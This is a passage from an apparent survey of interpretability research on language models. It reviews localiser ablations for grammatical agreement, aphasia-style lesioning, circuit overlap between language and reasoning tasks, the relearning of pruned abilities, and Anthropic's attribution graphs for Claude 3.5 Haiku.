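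Further tests suggest that "theory of mind" may be too specific a label for these units. Ablating them had a similar effect on tasks that required tracking objects as they changed. False-belief stories usually require this too, because the reader has to remember where something was when a character last saw it.

### Units for grammatical agreement

Sentences differ from non-words in many ways at once. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) applied the localiser to individual grammatical patterns, where the two versions of a sentence may differ by only a word. The sentences came from BLiMP, which has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 patterns. A typical pair might be "She saw these dogs" and "She saw this dogs". For each pattern, the units selected were the 1% with the highest t-values for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences.

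To check that the selection was reliable, the researchers split the pairs for each pattern in half and ran the localiser on each half. The two lists shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the pattern, compared with about 1% for random lists. The researchers then ablated the units found with one half and tested seven models on the other half. They repeated this with different numbers of units and, in one case, with an average as the replacement value.

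| Units ablated | Replacement value | Accuracy lost, localised units | Accuracy lost, random units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points | 5.5 |
| 1% | zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points | 4.5 |
| 5% | zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points | 1.2 |
| 1% | average | 7.88 points | 5.82 points | 1.4 |

Ablating the 0.5% of a model's units with the highest localiser scores does over five times as much damage as ablating the same number at random, but at 5% the damage is almost equal. The larger group includes units with lower scores, and removing 5% of units at random is enough to impair the model's grammar. Evidence of specialisation at one group size therefore doesn't establish it at another, and researchers should report results for several sizes.

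The last row needs caution because Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe replacing every ablated unit's value with one average over all units in all layers, rather than with that unit's own average. In five of the seven models this average was close to zero, so the test barely differed from zeroing. The much greater damage from random units probably comes mainly from GPT-2, whose average was often far from zero. Using each unit's own average would have better tested whether the damage depends on the replacement value.

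The loss also varies widely between models. Ablating the localised 1% of units lowered Gemma's score by 20.91 points and Mistral's by 12.72, but DeepSeek's by only 0.76, which is less than the average loss from ablating random units. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss falls from 7.61 points to 3.93.

How consistently the localiser found a pattern's units was also not significantly related to how much damage their removal did. A selective response shows that a unit's activity carries information about the contrast, but the rest of the model may make little use of that information. The localiser also reads each unit at the last token of the sentence, usually after any mistake has occurred, so it may select units that respond to a mistake, which are not necessarily the ones that help the model choose the right word.

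In grammatical agreement, the form of one word depends on another. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared agreement between subject and verb ("the dogs bark"), between determiner and noun ("these dogs"), and between a word such as "herself" and the person it refers to. Their main finding is that patterns from different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with each other on average, but only 6% to 8% with other grammatical patterns. They conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside these models, while most other categories from linguistic theory are not. No unit was on the list for all 67 patterns, which they take as evidence against general-purpose syntax units.

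One of their controls weakens the case for shared agreement units. They replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd in meaning but left them grammatical. Of the units found with these sentences, 13% were also agreement units. That overlap was larger than the one for other grammatical patterns and only slightly smaller than the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement. Some of the overlap between the agreement lists may therefore come from units that respond to any unexpected word.

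The researchers also compared languages in the Gemma model. Agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by about 10%, and those for Chinese and English by about 2%. Among 57 languages, those with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement. This pattern is hard to explain as an accident of the English test sentences, but it doesn't show that the shared units perform agreement. The researchers describe most of their evidence as correlational. They could test whether the units perform agreement by ablating those for subject-verb agreement and checking whether the model also makes more mistakes with "this" and "these".

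### Lesions modelled on aphasia

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and leave out much of the grammar, but understand relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If damaging different parts of a model produced these two patterns, that would be better evidence of internal organisation than a general fall in scores.

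Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, looked for such parts in OLMo, an ordinary transformer, and OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE replaces the MLP in each layer with 64 smaller ones, called experts, and uses only eight of them for each token. The researchers trained copies of each model on speech from people with one type of aphasia. They added up |gradient × weight| over the training steps to find the components most involved in learning that speech, then damaged those components in the original model.

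They scored the damaged models on questions from a standard clinical test, where a total below 93.8 out of 100 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Replacing up to 2% of components with random weights lowered the score, and damage to the chosen components lowered it more than the same amount of random damage. In OLMo, damaging the Broca components had almost the same effect as damaging the Wernicke components once the damage reached 2%. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke components lowered the score faster.

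Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that experts separate language functions better than ordinary layers do. But a faster fall in a total score doesn't show that a different ability has been lost. To show that, the scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming would have to fall in different proportions. The paper gives sample answers, such as OLMoE replying "Yes" to "How are you today?" after Broca damage, but one short answer is weak evidence. The comparison with random damage has the same problem as in the localiser studies, because components that are very important in training on aphasic speech may be very important for all text.

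*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) dealt with another problem. Damaged models often produce gibberish unlike anything a patient would say. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, three categories of aphasic speech and what they called "model scrambles", such as endless repetition and stray brackets. It was right about 83% of the time on new transcripts. They then used it to search for attention heads to disable.

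1. They disabled each head alone and ranked the heads by how much the model's answer resembled the target type of aphasia.
2. They disabled more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave the target type a probability above 50%.
3. They restored every head that they could without bringing the probability back to 50% or below.

The search covered 42 settings, one for each combination of seven models, two speaking tasks (telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich) and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's or Wernicke's). It succeeded in 38. Methods that chose parts using patients' transcripts, without the classifier, succeeded in at most ten. Human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the damaged models' answers.

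Hadad and colleagues show that removing certain attention heads can make a model sound like someone with aphasia, but their search was designed to find such heads. A model has so many possible combinations of heads that removing some of them might produce almost any style of speech, whatever those heads normally do. They also describe the final set as only locally minimal, so a quite different set might work as well. A better test is whether the same damage has the same effect on a task not used in the search. They report that the effects of disabling heads carried over to other tasks less well than the effects of another method, which adds a direction associated with aphasic speech to the model's activations.

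The sets of heads for different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, much as the Broca and Wernicke components in OLMo had almost the same effect. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* also describes an earlier study by Roll and colleagues, who concluded that the errors of damaged language models do not genuinely resemble human aphasia. The October researchers share some of that caution, and use the types of aphasia to classify how models fail without claiming that a model has its own Broca's area.

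### From a list of units to a mechanism

A localiser can find only the functions that someone has thought to test. Clustering, which Filan, Hod and their colleagues applied to image classifiers, doesn't require a contrast chosen in advance, but researchers must then work out what each cluster does. AlKhamissi and colleagues mention an earlier method for language models that also avoids a contrast. It trains a model further and looks for the weights that change least, assuming that these form the core of the model's language ability. That assumption is questionable, because a weight might also stay the same if the model doesn't use it to process the training text.

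Even if a localised group passed every control, researchers would still have only a list of units. To complete "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to encode that "keys" is plural, carry that information past "cabinet" and score "are" above "is". A list of agreement units doesn't show which of them, if any, take part in each step.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran their localiser separately on the outputs of attention and of the MLPs. Most of the units for agreement were MLP outputs, while patterns that can link distant words, such as a question word and its verb, relied more on attention. But agreement also needs attention, because only an attention head can move information from a subject such as "keys" to the position where the model must choose the verb. The localiser still doesn't identify which head does this or what signal it passes on.

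A model may spread information across many units rather than hold it in individual ones. If it represents "plural" as a direction across hundreds of units, each may respond only slightly, and a list of the top 1% of units will miss most of them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend localising units first, then using activation patching and searching for circuits. In LLaMA-3-8B, a localiser would reduce the number of units to examine from 131,072 to 1,310. This would save a lot of work if those 1,310 included the important units, but Jamaa and colleagues' results for mathematics and theory of mind suggest that they often don't.

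## Whether language models separate language from reasoning

Localisers pick units without checking that the model's answers depend on them, whereas circuit analysis ranks parts by their effect on the answer. Two teams have used circuit analysis to study whether language models handle language separately from reasoning, as people do. Hanna and colleagues found no single set of parts for language. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, concluded that models separate the two much as the brain does.

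### Language and thought in people

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence from brain scans and brain damage that language and reasoning are separate in people. The brain's language network responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about what others believe. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and handle complicated social situations.

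Mahowald and colleagues call knowledge of a language's rules and patterns formal competence, and the ability to use language in the world functional competence. "The dogs in my bedroom is asleep" is a formal mistake, while "All birds can fly" is a functional one. They suggest that a model would need separate mechanisms for formal competence in order to use language as people do. Some neuroscientists dispute that the brain has this separation, partly because the evidence for it relies so heavily on scans. Hanna and colleagues took no side in that dispute and asked only whether models have the separation.

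### Circuits for ten tasks

Hanna and colleagues chose five formal tasks and five functional ones. The formal tasks were making a verb agree with its subject, choosing "he" or "she", choosing "never" or "ever", naming the category that something belongs to, and forming the plural of an invented word such as "trult". The functional tasks were the one with Mary and John, remembering which object is in which box, remembering an object's colour, completing a date with a later year, and recalling a country's capital. They also ran the last task in reverse, from capital to country.

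They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they used an automatic search to rank the connections between attention heads and MLPs by estimated effect, then kept the fewest top-ranked connections that preserved 85% of the model's performance. The resulting circuits ranged from 0.71% of the model's connections for verb agreement to 3.00% for colours.

If models had one language region, the formal circuits should share many connections with each other and few with the functional circuits. The researchers measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits shared, divided by the number in at least one of them. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one. The circuits for grammar tasks therefore overlapped only slightly more with each other than with those for tasks about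 facts and dates. Overlap was much higher only between closely related tasks, such as the two versions of the capitals task (0.43).

Nearly all these overlaps were larger than chance would produce. The researchers found evidence against one possible explanation, that functional tasks contain formal ones because the model has to read the question. Functional circuits did not generally contain the formal circuits, and two tasks without sentences still overlapped with formal tasks by 0.09 on average. These tasks were arithmetic in symbols, tested in a single model, and repeating the last of four random tokens.

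Part of the overlap came from the MLPs. Every circuit included all of its model's MLPs, which formed a backbone from the early layers to the late ones. Excluding this backbone lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

Overlap treats every connection as equally important. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11, whether those 20 do most of the work or hardly any. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task reproduces the model's performance on another. They kept the circuit for task A, gave everything outside it values from an altered prompt, and ran the model on task B. The score is

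F = (c − a) / (m − a),

where m is the whole model's performance on task B, a is its performance when every part takes values from the altered prompt, and c is its performance with only task A's circuit left intact.

Suppose task B is to continue "The keys on the cabinet", and performance is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. In an invented example, the whole model scores 0.80, but it scores −0.80 when its internal values are replaced with those from "The key on the cabinet". If restoring the original values in the circuit for choosing pronouns raises the score to −0.62, then F = 0.18/1.60, or about 0.11.

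The real medians were 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between the groups, they were only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Clustering by this measure put all five formal tasks in a group of their own. The division became clearer when the researchers replaced connections with whole components in the analysis, and also when they replaced them with single coordinates of the components' outputs.

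The formal tasks have something in common, but a score of 0.11 is low. In the invented example, the model still assigns a much higher probability to the wrong verb. A circuit for one grammatical task usually can't perform another, though it helps a little. It barely helps with tasks about facts or dates.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues divided functional competence further, because neuroscientists associate different brain networks with different kinds of reasoning. They assembled 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. One pair is "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". In another, one prompt asks how Ali feels after winning a competition and the other asks how he feels after losing it.

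The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. The researchers used attribution patching to score every neuron inside the MLPs:

score = (activation on original prompt − activation on alternative prompt) × gradient.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 3 on "The keys on the table" and 1 on "The key on the table", and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. Another neuron might go from 6 to 1 but have a gradient of zero, so small changes in it don't affect the choice of verb. It scores zero, although a localiser might have picked it for its large difference in activity. The scores are estimates because the gradient describes only small changes. Hanna and colleagues had averaged gradients at several points between the two prompts to make their estimates more accurate. Han and colleagues used the simpler method and checked the results by ablation.

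For each task, Han and colleagues listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They compared the lists using the overlap measure that Hanna and colleagues used. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains.

For two lists of 1,000 neurons that share k, the overlap is k/(2,000 − k).

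| Lists compared | Neurons on both lists | Neurons on at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 229 | 1,771 | 12.9% |
| Different domains | 58 | 1,942 | 3.0% |
| Random lists, from a million neurons | 1 | 1,999 | 0.05% |

Two tasks from the same domain share only 229 of the 1,000 neurons listed for each. Tasks from different domains share few neurons, but far more than two random lists would.

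The researchers also used an algorithm to group the tasks by overlap, without giving it the domain labels. Its groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. The researchers set the number of groups to four, so the match supports how they sorted tasks into domains but not the number of domains.

### Ablating one task's neurons during another

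Han and colleagues tested whether the listed neurons affect behaviour by running the model on one task while altering the top neurons from another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost in other domains |
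|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The average loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain. Giving each domain equal weight reduces the average to 19.1 points. Some of those 380 pairs also consist of very similar tasks, such as adding two numbers and adding three. The social result was the weakest and was not statistically significant. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered social accuracy by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating social neurons did.

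For language, the result is a clear double dissociation. Ablating language neurons harmed language and barely affected reasoning, while ablating neurons from the other domains lowered language accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a single example, for which they ablated 5% of neurons rather than 0.1%, Han and colleagues also asked one model why a rubber band left in a hot car behaves differently from one kept at room temperature. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when its language neurons were set to zero, and it gave a fluent but wrong answer when its physical-reasoning neurons were set to zero.

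However, the design limits what "language neurons" can mean. The prompts "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =" have the same form, so a neuron that the model needs to read either one may have the same activation on both. That neuron would get a score of zero, and swapping its values would change nothing. The researchers also scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, when the model has already processed most of the question. Their method therefore finds neurons that help choose between "is" and "are", but may miss neurons that help the model understand a physics question.

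This may explain the contrast with AlKhamissi and colleagues' localiser study, in which models without their language units could no longer follow instructions. Zeroing is a better check because it also removes a value that stays the same in both prompts. When Han and colleagues zeroed the language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on other tasks. The listed neurons therefore seem unnecessary for reasoning, at least in that model. But the list might leave out neurons that serve both reading and reasoning.

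### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement over overlap disappears when Han and colleagues use longer lists.

| Share of neurons listed for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Overlap of random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

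The last row is close to Hanna and colleagues' result, where the medians of 0.15 and 0.11 also have a ratio of 1.4. Longer lists share more neurons by chance, but this accounts for only part of the change. The highest-scoring neurons are the most specialised, and lower-ranked ones tend to be used in many kinds of task.

Hanna and colleagues' circuits had to preserve 85% of the model's performance, so they probably included many of these general-purpose parts. Han and colleagues didn't test whether their 0.1% of neurons could perform a task without the others. A short list is better for finding specialised neurons, but it leaves out much of what the model uses.

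Whether two tasks appear to share parts also depends on the size of those parts. In their main analysis, Hanna and colleagues count a whole MLP as one part, although each MLP in the larger models has at least 27,000 neurons. Two tasks can depend on the same MLP but use different neurons inside it. Similarly, when Li and Subramani compared circuits, they found little selectivity among heads and layers but much more among neurons.

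Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with smaller units and still found no language region when they measured how much the circuits overlapped. But those units were coordinates of each component's output, not the neurons inside MLPs. Like the circuits of whole components, these circuits also took up around a quarter of the model. Two random selections of a quarter of the units would overlap by about 0.14, so a small specialised group would be hard to detect.

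The choice of language tasks explains less of the difference between the studies. Han and colleagues used eight, which include versions of all five of Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks, plus three on phrases such as "this dish" and "these dishes". The overlap within language was 9.9%, lower than the 0.15 in the earlier study, so the later study doesn't show a more unified language region. Instead, the overlap between language and everything else fell from 0.11 to 1.0%. The reasoning tasks differ more between the studies. Hanna and colleagues put names, capitals and dates in one group, while Han and colleagues used several similar tasks in each domain.

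Model size is harder to rule out, because the largest model in the earlier study had 8 billion parameters and the smallest in the later one had 24 billion. The smaller models also did poorly on some functional tasks, naming the right person in the Mary and John task only 55% to 79% of the time. But separation did not increase steadily with size among Han and colleagues' models. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in one with 32 billion and 4.3 in the largest. The separation could still develop between 8 and 24 billion parameters, and running the later procedure on one of the smaller models would help settle this.

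The two teams also differed in how they treated parts of the model that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues included these parts in their circuits because they ranked connections by the size of their effect in either direction, while Han and colleagues kept only neurons that support the right answer. Tasks might share many opposing parts if those parts generally restrain the model's confidence. In that case, leaving them out would make the tasks look more separate.

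The teams also intervened in the models, and the results agreed with those from counting shared parts. A circuit for one formal task was more useful for another formal task than for a functional one, and ablating the neurons for one language task harmed other language tasks more than it harmed reasoning. The evidence supports a partial separation, in which the neurons that most affect grammatical choices differ from those that most affect reasoning, but the model also relies on many parts for both.

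Neither study found a close counterpart in language models to the brain's language network, which responds to both grammar and word meaning without a clear division between them. When each task's list has 1,000 neurons, an overlap of 9.9% means that two language tasks share only about 180. The comparison may understate how similar the models are to the brain, because a brain scan averages over very many neurons and could hide a similar division within the brain's language network.

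### Whether shared vocabulary explains the domains

Han and colleagues' domains differ in subject matter as well as in the kind of thinking they require. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template. A neuron that responds to words about feelings could appear on the list for several social tasks without contributing to any reasoning about people.

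As a control, the researchers ran the 46 tasks on GPT-2 small, which can represent the meanings of such words but can't do most of the reasoning. A model gets credit only if it answers both prompts in a pair correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on language but 3% on formal reasoning, 5% on physical reasoning and 9% on social reasoning, mostly because it gave both prompts the same answer. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times overlap across them, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. This suggests that GPT-2 separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

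This shows that the prompts alone don't produce the four groups. It is weaker evidence about what the groups in larger models mean. Attribution patching identifies neurons that change the answer from one prompt to the other, and GPT-2's answer rarely changed, so the method had little chance of finding neurons that respond to vocabulary. GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and has no training in following instructions.

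As a more direct control, the researchers compared the prompts themselves. They measured the similarity of every pair of tasks in four ways, then grouped the tasks by each measure.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Match with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Meanings of whole sentences | 0.39 |
| Average meanings of words | 0.36 |
| Word counts | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input representations | 0.04 |

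They also used regression to test whether tasks in the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The overlap was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations higher than predicted with three of the similarity measures, but only 0.14 higher with the one that compared sentence meanings. All four results were statistically significant. Similar meanings therefore can't account for all of the grouping, but they may account for much of it, and a richer measure of meaning might account for more.

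Arithmetic provides some of the best evidence against the objection. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic tasks in different formats use the same neurons, even though "132 − 129 =" and the same problem written in words share almost no text. But the answers are numbers in both formats, and the similarity measures covered only the prompts. Because the neuron scores come from the position just before the answer, some of the shared neurons may simply make the model more likely to output number words and digits.

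Asking two questions about the same scene would distinguish these possibilities. A prompt might describe Luca dropping Mei's favourite vase onto a stone floor, then ask either what happens to the vase or how Mei feels. Tsvilodub and colleagues matched some of their localiser stories in this way. If the physical and social neurons were still separate when the scene was identical, the scene's vocabulary could not be the reason. The researchers would also have to match the types of answer, however.

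### Removing an ability and retraining the model

Han and colleagues' results seem encouraging for the proposal to delete modules that produce unwanted behaviour, because damage to one domain largely spared the others. But their main ablation gave neurons values from a prompt with a different right answer, which pushed the model towards a mistake rather than deleting anything. In Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried average values and zeros, which are closer to deletion.

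| Domain | Accuracy lost, values from the alternative prompt | Accuracy lost, average values | Accuracy lost, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

Zeroing the top neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on the other social tasks by only 1.5 points, so the model kept most of its ability. Disabling more neurons would also harm other domains. When the researchers instead replaced neurons' values with those from alternative prompts, increasing the share replaced from 0.1% to 5% raised the average drop within a domain from 18.3 to 43.0 points and the drop in other domains from 2.0 to 16.6.

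Choosing neurons differently may improve this trade-off. In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons that mattered much more for a target ability than for the model's overall performance. They used this selective pruning to remove coding ability, and found specialised neurons in both the MLPs and the attention layers. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) objects that the extent of such pruning's effect on a model's general capabilities is unknown. Pruning could also remove abilities that the researchers didn't measure.

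Models can also regain pruned abilities through retraining. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes an experiment on small language models trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. Removing the neurons most important for this task greatly reduced their performance. The researchers then retrained the damaged models on the task. After two passes through the training data, one model's score was within 0.022 of its original value, on a scale from 0 to 1. After eight passes, it matched or exceeded the original.

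That experiment retrained the models on the same ability the researchers had removed. An engineer who had pruned deception would instead retrain on text chosen to exclude it, so the result doesn't show that deception would return. But the remaining neurons could quickly take over the removed function, which should worry anyone releasing a pruned model that others can train further.

Larger deletions can be surprisingly easy to repair. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) pruned models specialised for mathematics and code, removing the neurons that contributed least to the specialised ability so as to preserve it. Removing about 30% to 35% of neurons lowered accuracy but left much of the ability intact. Further training recovered much of the loss, especially in the models that had lost the most neurons. Choosing which neurons to remove by how selectively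 they responded preserved more accuracy than choosing at random, which is evidence of specialisation. But a model that still works after losing a third of its neurons must have considerable redundancy, which makes an unwanted ability harder to remove permanently.

### What the selected neurons compute

Han and colleagues' list of neurons for two-digit addition has well over a thousand entries, each with an estimated effect on the answer. It doesn't show which neurons represent the digits, how the model carries a 1, or whether the neurons that addition shares with computer code perform the same operation in both. Answering these questions would take the kind of analysis that explained a small network's modular addition as rotation around a circle.

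The lists also leave out attention heads, although subject-verb agreement depends on them to carry information from the subject to the verb. The circuits from Hanna and colleagues do include attention heads and connections, but an automatic search selected these parts, and the researchers didn't work out what each one contributes. Even the role of the MLP backbone is uncertain. Some researchers think MLPs store facts, while others have found that they assemble words from tokens or carry out steps specific to one task.

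It is also unclear why training separates these abilities. Brain regions may specialise because keeping most neurons inactive saves energy, but a language model's training does not penalise active neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that separation prevents interference. A detective novel may require a model to follow grammar, motives and the path of a bullet at once, and changing shared neurons to improve one ability could damage another. Han's team examined only finished models, so they didn't test this explanation. Researchers could test it by training similar models on texts that mix the abilities to different degrees, then measuring whether more mixing leads to more separate neurons.

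## Both approaches applied to large commercial models

Most of the networks explained so far were small, old or openly available. Anthropic has studied its own commercial models with both approaches. In 2025, its researchers traced the steps that led a Claude model to particular answers. In 2026, a group that included some of them looked for one broad structure used in many kinds of reasoning.

### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

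Tracing a computation through a large model's neurons is difficult because so many are polysemantic. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from their inputs.

Each feature reads the running sum at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ,

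a_ℓ = g(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ,

where x is the running sum, a is the list of feature activations, E and D are learned weights, and g sets weak activations to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate ŷ and the MLP's real output, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Letting features write to later layers shortens the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read but may be less faithful. In the layer-by-layer version, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, and if the real model does this too, the shorter explanation omits it.

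The substitute is far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, using passages whose next token the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With 10 million features, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's half the time. That result may not hold for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Its largest substitute had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the research model.

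To explain a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement by adding the difference between the real MLP output and the estimate at every layer and position, and by holding the attention patterns at their real values. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

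### How an attribution graph is drawn

An attribution graph shows how the corrected replacement produces one chosen output token. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors that the researchers added back. The strength of a connection is the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two features.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 0.6. If a "state" feature contributes 0.2 and an error node another 0.2, the two features account for 80% of the input to "Texas". Nothing feeds into an error node, so nobody can trace the remaining 20% further back.

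These gaps compound along a path. If the answer "Austin" also gets 80% of its input from "Texas" and 20% from errors, only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score, which counts each explained input (0.80 here), and a replacement score, which counts only complete paths (0.64 here). In a real graph, for the completion of "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37.

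Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes with the least influence on the output. The researchers report the trade-off involved in this removal for a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "IASG".

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

People then name the features, mainly by reading passages in which they are active, and group those that play the same role. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered was that the word begins with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed. Wang and colleagues had tested whether the GPT-2 circuit was sufficient to produce the answer. Ameisen and colleagues didn't test their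 simplified diagrams this way, because the diagrams often leave out uninteresting but necessary parts.

### From Dallas to Austin

The team applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Haiku. In the best-known example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model could do this by using a memorised association between the two cities or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas.

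The graph suggests that Haiku does both. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital city. Together, these two groups raise the score of "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to features that promote saying "Austin", bypassing Texas.

To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself and checked whether later groups weakened as the graph predicted. They also replaced the Texas features with features from similar prompts about other places, which changed Haiku's answer to "Sacramento" for California, "Atlanta" for Georgia and "Victoria" for British Columbia. These replacements are better evidence than the suppression because the two-step account predicts a specific wrong answer each time. If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, replacing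 the Texas features would not have changed its answer in this way.

Interventions of this kind are a weaker test than they seem. When researchers hold attention patterns fixed, suppressing one feature will almost certainly weaken the features it connects to directly, because the graph's connections come from the same fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the effects further along are a real test. To get a clear result, they often had to push a group of features to the opposite of its normal value rather than to zero, and they usually reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

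They also ran broader checks on the research model. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when they disturbed the model and its corrected replacement in the same way, the two diverged more with each layer. The graphs therefore predict effects on nearby layers better than effects on distant ones.

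Experiments on arithmetic gave mixed results. On "36 + 59", Haiku used one group of features for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as though Haiku had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the answer was 91.

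### Prompts the graphs could not explain

The researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is their own judgement, not a measured success rate, and the published examples come from that quarter.

Many of the method's failures involve attention. Asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers "B". The graph shows that a feature for text following "(B)" promotes this answer, but not how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Haiku did that while computing its attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Earlier studies of induction heads could explain such patterns, so the newer method is worse in this respect.

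Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware and Haiku refused it, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. Another weakness is that the graphs normally show only active features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that stay off when it recognises a name, and explaining a wrong answer may require knowing why they stayed off.

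Using more features doesn't solve all of this, because larger transcoders split concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. So a graph for one prompt may be hard to apply to a very similar prompt.

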